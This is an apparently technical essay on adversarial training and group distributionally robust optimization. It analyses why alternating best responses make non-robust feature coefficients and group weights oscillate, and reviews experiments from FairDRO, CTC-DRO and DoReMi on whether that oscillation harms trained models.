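The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero for examples that the classifier gets right by a margin of at least 1. The second penalises large coefficients.

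To do the most damage, the adversary lowers the score of the correct class as far as the limit allows:

δ = −y r sign(w).

Every example in a class gets the same shift. The model's best response is to train to the optimum on the shifted data.

A feature is robust if |μ_i| is greater than r and non-robust otherwise. Suppose r = 0.3 and a feature with mean 0.1 in class +1 has a positive coefficient. The adversary subtracts 0.3 in class +1 and adds 0.3 in class −1. The feature's mean in class +1 is now −0.2, so a high value now suggests class −1 instead of class +1. A model trained on this data gives the feature a negative coefficient. The adversary then pushes the other way, and the mean in class +1 becomes 0.4. A robust feature with mean 0.6 in class +1 still has mean 0.3 after the attack, so a high value still suggests class +1.

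Balcan and colleagues prove that this reversal happens in general. If a non-robust feature's coefficient is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and if it is negative, it is zero or positive in the next.

### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the data has one robust feature x_1, which equals y with probability 0.8 and −y otherwise, so its mean is 0.6y. It also has one non-robust feature x_2 = 0.1y, and r = 0.3 and λ = 1. The penalty is strong enough that every example keeps a positive hinge loss throughout, so the expected hinge loss is linear in w. The model's best response is the vector of feature means in class +1 after the attack.

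| Round | Adversary's shift in class +1 | Means after the shift | Model's coefficients | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 1.025 |
| 1 | −0.3 and −0.3 | 0.3 and −0.2 | 0.3 and −0.2 | 1.055 |
| 2 | −0.3 and +0.3 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 1.115 |
| 3 | −0.3 and −0.3 | 0.3 and −0.2 | 0.3 and −0.2 | 1.055 |

The coefficient of the robust feature settles immediately. The other coefficient alternates between −0.2 and 0.4 forever, and both of the resulting classifiers have a higher robust loss than the one trained without an adversary. They are even worse than a classifier with all coefficients at zero, whose loss is 1.

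The equilibrium has coefficients 0.3 and 0 and a robust loss of 0.955. The model stays there only if the adversary shifts x_2 by −0.1, which cancels the feature's mean so that using it would not reduce the loss. Since the coefficient of x_2 is zero, any other shift of x_2 gives the same loss, the same kind of indifference as at the saddle point of the two-group game. The formula for the worst perturbation leaves x_2 unchanged because sign(0) is 0. The feature then regains its mean of 0.1 and the model uses it again, so the cycle restarts even from the equilibrium classifier.

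Averaging over the cycle gives a coefficient of 0.1 and a shift of 0 for x_2, while the equilibrium values are 0 and −0.1.

### The theorems and their conditions

The general proof of non-convergence starts from the sign reversal. If a coefficient reaches or crosses zero in every round, each change is at least as large as the coefficient's previous absolute value. If the coefficients converged, these changes would shrink to zero, so the limit could not use any non-robust feature.

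Balcan and colleagues rule out such a limit for data with one robust feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many non-robust ones with positive means. Let m be the length of the vector of non-robust means, and let σ be at least 1 and no smaller than any feature's standard deviation. If r is more than twice every non-robust mean and

p < 1 − σ/(2m) − λ/(4m²) − σ/√(2λ),

then the model always keeps a fixed minimum share of its squared coefficients on non-robust features, and alternating best responses do not converge.

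This condition is demanding. For example, with p = 0.8, σ = 1, λ = 50 and non-robust means of 0.1, 22,500 non-robust features are enough to satisfy it. It is not necessary for cycling, since the game in the table cycles with a single non-robust feature.

The equilibrium results assume only that the means are symmetric and the features are independent. A pure equilibrium exists, in which neither player randomises. All equilibria share the same classifier, which gives every non-robust feature a coefficient of zero, though the adversary's perturbation may differ. Balcan and colleagues construct an equilibrium by letting the adversary shift each robust feature by the full r and each non-robust feature by its own mean.

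The coefficients of non-robust features must be zero because, on examples with a positive loss, the adversary must use the full shift against every feature with a nonzero coefficient. After that shift, a non-robust feature doesn't lower the loss on average but still adds to the penalty, so the model does better without it.

"Robust" here refers only to means. A feature whose class means are 2.1r apart is robust by this definition, even though the two classes can overlap almost completely after the attack. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

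### What the experiments compare

As an alternative to alternating best responses, Balcan and colleagues insert the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss:

E max(0, 1 − y w·x + r‖w‖₁) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They minimise this directly, call the procedure optimal adversarial training, and prove that its solution also ignores non-robust features. Wherever no coefficient is exactly zero, its gradient equals the gradient on freshly perturbed data. Optimal adversarial training by gradient steps is therefore max-oracle descent under another name, and the experiments compare it with a model that takes several steps before the adversary answers.

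The first test used artificial data with 10,000 training examples. One feature matched the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 others each had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, with r = 0.02. Each of the 2,000 is weak, but their sum has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 0.45, so together they identify the class almost perfectly until an adversary shifts them. The alternating procedure reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Optimal adversarial training reached 70% on both, which is what the one robust feature allows. Over the 50 rounds, the alternating model's coefficients kept changing by fluctuating amounts, while those of the optimally trained model were steadier.

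This run does not satisfy the theorem's condition, and no value of λ would with this data. The model also trained with Adam rather than to an exact optimum. The run therefore does not test the theorem, but non-convergence seems more common than the theorem guarantees.

The second test used a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a collection of digit images. Both procedures took five gradient steps per round, with r = 64/255. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with optimal adversarial training and 20% with the alternating procedure. The classifier's coefficients changed almost three times as much per round with the alternating procedure. At r = 96/255, robust accuracy was about 50% with optimal adversarial training and 0% with the alternating procedure, and at r = 128/255 it was 0% with both.

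Balcan and colleagues then varied the number of gradient steps per round. With one step, the alternating procedure and optimal adversarial training had similar robust accuracy. From there, the alternating procedure's accuracy fell by 10 points with two steps and by almost 20 with three, while optimal adversarial training improved slightly with more steps. Danskin's theorem predicts the one-step result, although they call it surprising, since both procedures follow the same gradient if the adversary responds after every step. This experiment is the most useful in the paper for choosing a training method, because it relates the loss of accuracy to how far the model moves between the adversary's responses.

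### What carries over to group weights

The theorem shows that the classifier does not converge when it trains to the optimum for each perturbation. It does not cover single gradient steps, so it does not show that adversarial training as Madry and colleagues practise it fails to converge. It also does not explain the oscillating group weights that Jung and colleagues saw, because their model never trained to the optimum between updates.

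With small gradient steps, however, the example with two features behaves much like the two-group game. For a step size of 0.01, the coefficient of x_2 ends up between −0.002 and 0.004. The adversary's shift of x_2 keeps jumping between −0.3 and +0.3. The shift is −0.3 in about two thirds of the rounds, so it averages about −0.1, the equilibrium value.

Smoothing the adversary works less well when it perturbs inputs than when it reweights groups. Averaging its shifts would work in this example because the loss is linear in the shift. The average would approach −0.1 and the coefficient would approach zero. A network's loss is not concave in the perturbation, so the average of two harmful perturbations may be harmless. For example, brightening and darkening an image by the same amount may both fool the model, but the average of the two changes leaves the image as it was. Averaging would also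 require storing thousands of numbers per image instead of one weight per group.

### Oscillation in later work

The sign reversal still matters when the model takes gradient steps, if the steps are large or there are very many features. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study linear logistic regression against the exact worst perturbation, on data that some linear classifier can separate even under attack. They prove that for any constant step size, the direction of the coefficient vector converges to the one with the largest margin under attack. The error shrinks very slowly, with order log log t / log t after t steps, and they give a dataset on which it shrinks no faster.

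The loss can behave much worse than the direction. For any radius r below 2 and any sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is above a constant that depends only on r, whatever the step size. If training continues indefinitely, the loss rises infinitely often. In standard logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step.

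The dataset is a single example with one large feature and many features smaller than r. The coefficients of the small features swing around zero, and the combined effect of these minor swings outweighs the progress on the large feature. The construction needs 16T⁴ small features, which is about 286 million for r = 1 and T = 65. On any fixed dataset of the kind studied, the loss still tends to zero at a rate of roughly 1/t, so the result mainly shows that no single rate holds for all problems.

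They also trained four types of neural network on CIFAR-10 and tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with the perturbations held fixed. In most of the standard runs, sharpness rose to about 2 divided by the step size, the level at which gradient steps start to overshoot, and stayed near it. With an adversary, it rose and then oscillated while trending downward. Small random perturbations did not produce this decline, so changing data alone does not explain it. Low sharpness does not guarantee that the robust loss will fall, because sharpness is measured without the adversary's response to each step.

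In deep networks, the visible symptom is robust accuracy that jumps between epochs. Liu and colleagues observed this with several training methods on CIFAR-10 and traced it, in a small artificial example, to a decision boundary that moved too far within one epoch. That example used a high learning rate of 0.5, which could cause oscillation even without an adversary. Their remedy smooths the model instead of the adversary. After epoch n, they replace the parameters with a weighted average of the previous average, which has weight (n + 1)/(n + 10), and the newly trained parameters. By epoch 120, the new parameters have a weight of only 7%. If the model in the two-feature game moved only 7% of the way to each best response, the coefficient of x_2 would swing between about −0.014 and 0.028 instead of −0.2 and 0.4.

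With this mixing and an extra loss term, robust accuracy under a strong set of attacks was 48.8% at the best checkpoint and 48.0% at the last. With standard adversarial training, it fell from 46.3% to 41.4%. Part of that drop comes from overfitting late in training, so it does not isolate the damage from oscillation. On a larger network, mixing without the extra term raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 but 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

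Similar trouble appears when the adversary is a trained network. *UniGame* (2025) describes a small network that learns to perturb a model for images and text. When the perturbing network trained alone for a long time, its attacks reached their maximum success rate before the model adapted, and the two then oscillated as the model caught up. Short alternating updates worked better, with the adversary's learning rate set to 250 times the model's. These unequal rates are consistent with the theory of two-time-scale steps.

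### Combining perturbations with group weights

A September 2025 method puts both adversaries into one game. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, address the problem that a group's training data may not represent the group well, for example because the sample is small or the population has changed. One adversary weights the groups, and another shifts the data within each group. Each round has four steps:

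1. For every training example, the second adversary takes 100 gradient steps towards a higher loss, minus γ times a cost for moving away from the original example.
2. The program averages these penalised losses within each group.
3. The first adversary updates the group weights with an exponentiated-gradient step of size 0.1.
4. The model takes one gradient step on the weighted loss.

The perturbing adversary therefore approximates a best response, while the group weights move gradually.

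Konti and colleagues prove that the model's parameters become nearly stationary, with the number of rounds growing as 1/s⁶ for a target slope s, the same order as for two-time-scale steps without perturbations. The theorem does not cover whether the group weights converge. It also requires γ to exceed the curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs, so that each example has a single worst perturbation. The main experiment uses γ = 0.0001, which would satisfy this condition only if the network were almost linear in its inputs. A penalty this weak probably limits the perturbations less than the number and size of the ascent steps do.

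The task in the experiment is to predict income on the Adult data for six groups, defined by race and income level. To create a shift, Konti and colleagues trained on data with equal shares of every education level and tested on the natural shares. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Training method | Average accuracy over groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.7% | 8.2% |
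| Perturbations only | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group weights only | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Both | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy comes from the group weights. Perturbations alone lowered accuracy in that group, but they added 5.2 points when combined with the weights. If the published spreads for the last two rows (3.9 and 6.1 points) are standard deviations over the ten runs, that gain is a little more than two standard errors. The reported γ was also the best of the values tried, although worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% for all of them.

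## Whether oscillating weights harm the trained model

After robust training, users normally keep the parameters θ and discard the adversary's weights. If oscillating weights leave θ just as good, best responses need no smoothing and keep their better guarantee for the parameters. If the oscillation makes θ worse, that guarantee is less useful than it seems.

### Why the jumps may be harmless

In the two-group game with step size 0.01, the adversary moved all the weight back and forth between the groups, but the robust loss stayed within 0.04 of its minimum. The jumps helped, because alternating between the groups supplied the mixture of gradients that keeps the model near the point where their losses are equal.

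A falling learning rate protects the parameters further. Jung and colleagues use cosine annealing, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. If the schedule ends at zero, as is usual, the rate is below 5% of its initial value during the last ten of their 70 epochs, so jumps that late can hardly change the parameters.

### How the jumps can reach the parameters

With a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.01, max-oracle descent on the same game settles into a cycle of five rounds.

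| Round of the cycle | θ | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 1.95 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 1.61 |
| 3 | −0.38 | 1.89 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 1.81 |
| 5 | −0.28 | 1.64 |

The last checkpoint is one of these five models, depending on when training stops. The worst of them is barely better than the model trained with equal weights and no adversary, which has a loss of 2. With the weights held at (0.375, 0.625), θ moves smoothly to −0.25 at the same step size, so the swings come from the jumps in the weights and not from the step size alone.

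Keeping the weight on one group for many rounds is more dangerous than alternating quickly. Even with a step size of 0.01, an adversary that kept all the weight on group 1 for 50 rounds would move θ from −0.25 to 0.54, where the robust loss is 3.39.

Extreme weights also make the gradients noisier. Suppose each batch contains equally many examples from n groups, and single-example gradients vary equally in every group. The variance of the weighted batch gradient is then proportional to

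n Σ q_i² = 1 + Σ (1/n)(nq_i − 1)².

The chi-square ball limits the last sum to ρ. On FairDRO's ball, every best response to unequal losses lies on the boundary, so the variance is (1 + ρ) times the variance under equal weights. An average of different best responses lies inside the ball and adds less variance. At ρ = 100, the largest radius Jung and colleagues tried, the factor is 101. If smoothing brings the two weights to 1.5 and −0.5, the factor is 5. Resampling would avoid this extra variance, but a program cannot draw examples with negative probability.

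### FairDRO with and without smoothing

Jung and colleagues tested their smoothed update by removing it on two datasets, Adult and COMPAS. Their fairness measure takes the largest accuracy gap between groups within each class and averages it over the classes. If two groups have accuracies of 80% and 70% in one class and 90% and 86% in the other, the measure is 7 points. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of all the group accuracies across classes, which is 81.5% in this example.

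For each method, they searched over its settings (for FairDRO, the radius ρ) and chose the model with the smallest gap among those that kept at least 95% of ordinary training's accuracy. That threshold is 77.85% on Adult and 60.13% on COMPAS. They averaged their results over four random seeds.

The last two columns of the table give values that the paper does not report but that can be calculated because both datasets have two groups and two classes. Subtracting half the gap from the balanced accuracy gives the accuracy of the worse-off group in each class, averaged over the two classes, and adding half the gap gives the same average for the better-off group.

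| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Gap | Worse-off groups | Better-off groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 81.95 | 6.83 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| Adult, FairDRO without smoothing | 81.55 | 5.76 | 78.7 | 84.4 |
| Adult, FairDRO with smoothing | 79.23 | 1.99 | 78.2 | 80.2 |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 63.29 | 14.51 | 56.0 | 70.5 |
| COMPAS, FairDRO without smoothing | 61.86 | 5.50 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| COMPAS, FairDRO with smoothing | 61.97 | 5.20 | 59.4 | 64.6 |

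Jung and colleagues conclude that stable weights can significantly narrow the gap. Their results on COMPAS, the dataset on which they plotted the oscillation, offer almost no support for this. Smoothing changed the gap there by 0.30 points, while the smoothed method's standard deviation across seeds was 0.92. If both versions vary that much, separating such a difference from zero by two standard errors would take about 75 runs of each. The model trained with visibly oscillating weights was about as fair and as accurate as the one trained with smooth weights.

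The Adult result is too large to be chance. The paper gives no standard deviation for the unsmoothed runs, but it would have to be about 3.7 points, ten times that of the smoothed runs, to bring the difference within two standard errors. The selection rule also strengthens the result. An unsmoothed model with much lower accuracy would still have met the rule's threshold, so apparently none of the radii tried gave a smaller gap while keeping accuracy above it.

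However, smoothing narrowed the gap on Adult by making predictions worse for the better-off groups. Their average accuracy fell by 4.2 points, while the worse-off groups' fell by 0.4 points. The paper reports no worst-group accuracy for the unsmoothed runs.

It is also unclear whether oscillation caused the difference on Adult, because the paper does not plot the unsmoothed weights there or give the radius chosen for either version. A smoothed variant of FairDRO without negative weights scored 81.53 and 5.76, almost the same as the unsmoothed version. Smoothing may help by making large radii usable, with the negative weights at those radii then closing the gap. Without smoothing, large radii may have failed the accuracy threshold or left a wider gap.

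The theory of zero-sum games also does not settle whether oscillating weights harm the model. Jung and colleagues describe FairDRO as non-zero-sum, because the adversary responds to error rates while the model lowers its cross-entropy. The adversary's switching can equalize the error rates, but the average weights then need not give the model with the lowest worst-group error rate or cross-entropy.

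### Swinging weights in speech recognition

In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring weight stability and worst-group performance together. They fine-tuned two speech models, MMS and XLS-R, to transcribe six languages at a time, with each language as a group. Their main measure is the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript. Extra characters can push it above 100%.

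The table gives error rates in percent for the set of languages they used in their ablation.

| Training | MMS, worst language | MMS, average | XLS-R, worst language | XLS-R, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0 | 26.0 | 114.8 | 29.9 |
| Standard group DRO | 62.2 | 29.2 | 92.9 | 36.8 |
| CTC-DRO | 57.5 | 24.3 | 71.5 | 23.8 |
| CTC-DRO without smoothing | 102.1 | 97.9 | 194.2 | 61.4 |

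In the XLS-R run with standard group DRO, the weights swung between values near 0 and near 1, and for long periods a single language held nearly all the weight. This adversary used multiplicative updates, so a gradual update rule does not guarantee steady weights. CTC-DRO's weights fluctuated much less, and only the weights for German and English, which had low error rates, ever fell below 0.1.

These results are the best evidence that unstable weights do harm, but part of the table conflicts with this. There, standard group DRO reduced the worst language's error by 22 to 28 points compared with ordinary training, though its average error was higher. Such reductions were not typical. Across all 14 combinations of model and training data, standard group DRO raised the worst language's error in seven and the average error in every one.

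The smoothing also changes the adversary's goal. Its update is

q_i ← q_i exp(ηL_i/(q_i + α)),

followed by rescaling, so a group that already has a large weight gains less. The standard adversary maximises Σ q_i L_i. This one maximises Σ log(q_i + α)L_i, and at the optimum q_i + α is proportional to the loss, as long as all the weights are positive. With two groups, losses of 1.5 and 1.0, and α = 0.1, its weights settle at 0.62 and 0.38, while the standard adversary eventually puts everything on the first group. If α is close to zero and the weights are at their optimum, the model in effect lowers the sum of the squared group losses, a milder aim than lowering the highest one.

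A milder aim may suit this task better, because the training loss is a poor measure of how badly the model recognises each language. The loss grows with recording length, so standard group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which has many long recordings but was among the best-recognised languages. A steady large weight on Spanish would also have done harm.

The version without smoothing also adds up the losses in a batch, whereas standard group DRO averages them. Its adversary therefore probably takes larger steps, which may explain why it did so much worse. Bartelds and colleagues also report the checkpoint that did best on the worst language in the development data, which hides any damage from stopping training at a bad moment.

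Other experiments provide less evidence. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) plots the group weights and reports accuracy for minority groups, but does not vary how steady the weights are. STaR-DRO, the method of Fodeh and colleagues, beat standard group DRO, but it combines running averages of the losses with several other changes, so it is unclear whether steadier weights were the reason. In translation, iterated best response beat primal-dual training by half a BLEU point, but weight stability was not measured. Sagawa and colleagues mention instability, also without a measure of weight stability.

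### When the weights are the product

Oscillation matters most when a developer keeps the weights and discards the model. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO in this way to decide how much web text, code, books and other material a language model should train on. The procedure has three stages:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture of the domains.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO. The adversary uses exponentiated gradient on the excess loss, the amount by which the proxy's loss on each token exceeds the reference model's, with negative values set to zero.
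3. Average the adversary's weights over the whole run, and train a much larger model on data sampled in those proportions.

After each update, the program also mixes in a thousandth part of uniform weights, so no domain's weight can reach zero.

Averaging the weights follows from the theory, because with low regret and convex losses the averaged pair is close to a saddle point, while the last pair may not be. The third stage trains a new model to the optimum for fixed weights, which is the model's move in exact iterated best response. In the two-group game, training with the average weights (0.375, 0.625) gives the robust solution θ = −0.25. Training with the last weights of an oscillating run would give θ = 1 or θ = −1, with robust losses of 5 and 4 respectively. The average also has to be accurate, since an error of 0.05 in q_1 moves the new model by 0.1 and raises its robust loss to 1.72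 or 1.82, depending on the direction.

For neural networks this is only a heuristic. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample in which no fixed weights lead to the robust solution, so even a perfect average of the weights would fail to reach it.

In the first results, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with domain weights from a 280-million-parameter proxy averaged 26.6% on five question-answering and text-completion tasks, compared with 20.0% for a model trained on the default mixture of The Pile, a collection of 22 text domains. Perplexity improved on all 22 domains, including those given less weight than in the default mixture.

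The averaged weights do depend on how the proxy run is set up. A 280-million-parameter proxy gave 61% of the weight to one web collection, Pile-CC, and 10% to another, OpenWebText2. A 1-billion-parameter proxy gave them 12% and 33%. *RegMix* (2024) treats this as a sign of instability, while Xie and colleagues suspect that there are several local optima. A model may also learn much the same things from both collections, so that many splits between them would balance the gradients equally well. The choice of proxy still mattered, because the larger proxy's weights raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score only to 22.4%.

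The weights also depend on the length of the run. In *Chameleon* (2025), the weight DoReMi gives to scientific papers is 0.251 after 1,000 steps, 0.172 after 2,000, 0.095 after 5,000 and 0.057 after 10,000. If these are averages from a single run, the weight averaged only 0.019 over the second half, and the final figure mostly reflects the start of training. Averaging over all steps cancels oscillation but keeps the effect of these high early weights. Leaving out the first part of the run would reduce that effect.

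Xie and colleagues plot weights that change quickly at first and become much steadier after 50,000 of 200,000 steps. The plot shows a running average over roughly the last 100 steps, so it could hide faster oscillation.

### Changing weights against fixed averages

DoReMi also lets us compare a model trained while the weights change with a new model of the same size trained with the weights fixed at their average. The table gives the log-perplexity on the worst domain (lower is better).

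| Parameters | Default mixture | Proxy with changing weights | New model with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

The proxy was worse than the new model at every size, and worse than the default mixture at the three larger sizes. This fits the claim that moving weights harm the model, but the proxy also used weighted gradients while the new model used resampling, and Xie and colleagues attribute the proxy's worse results to that difference. *TANDEM* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different weighting method. Its proxy, trained while the weights adapted, did worse than both a model retrained on the weights it had found and one trained on uniform weights.

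### How the averaged mixtures have fared since

DoReMi's mixtures are still a common baseline, and *GEM* (2026) uses its time-averaged weights for comparison. DoReMi's gains in recent tests are smaller than those first reported. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), a small language model averaged 35.4% on nine tasks with uniform weights and 36.5% with DoReMi's. A method that dynamically adjusts the weights based on the losses reached 37.2%, so changing weights do not always produce a worse model than a fixed average.

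*DataFlex* (2026) found that DoReMi beat the natural proportions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. However, the best score of any method was 26.04%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Perplexity is more informative when scores are this close to chance. DoReMi had the lowest overall perplexity on the smaller of two datasets, and a method that learns the weights while the final model trains had the lowest on the larger one.

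Elsewhere DoReMi did no better than uniform weights. *HERMES* (2026) divided its documents into 256 groups in four ways. Replacing uniform weights with DoReMi's lowered average accuracy in three cases and made no difference in the fourth, though the paper draws no general conclusion from this. DoReMi also did poorly in *TANDEM* when data was scarce. According to that paper, the reference model, trained on uniform weights, overfitted the small domains and gave misleading excess losses. Zhou and colleagues had met the same problem in translation, when a baseline model memorised its smallest languages. Averaging the weights cannot correct this error, because the adversary receives misleading losses throughout the run.

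### The comparison that is missing

The FairDRO and CTC-DRO ablations both change the average weights along with their fluctuations. A decisive experiment would keep the average the same and vary only the jumps. With two groups, it could consist of three training runs from the same random seed:

1. Train with unsmoothed best responses and record the weights.
2. Replace each recorded weight with its average over the surrounding ten epochs, and train again on this smooth path.
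3. Train a third time with weights drawn at random from the two extremes, with probabilities that make the expected weights follow the smooth path.

The second and third runs have the same expected weights, and the adversary does not respond to the model in either, so a consistent difference between them must come from the jumps. The first and third runs both jump across the full width of the uncertainty set, so comparing them shows how much the adversary's reaction to the model helps in the first run.

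Both players should use the same loss, with one fixed radius and no negative weights. The researchers should report the worst group's loss at the last epoch and its spread over the last ten epochs, not just the best checkpoint. They should also repeat the runs at several constant learning rates, with weights that change every step, every ten steps or every epoch. The harm should grow with the distance the model moves between weight changes. COMPAS would be a convenient first dataset. It has about 6,000 defendants and needs only logistic regression, so even 75 seeds per condition would take little compute.

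In the two-group game, with a step size of 0.01 and weights that can change every step, the smooth path leads to a robust loss of 1.5625, and best responses keep it below 1.601. Random jumps of the same size, with group 1 drawn 37.5% of the time, give an average robust loss of about 1.73.
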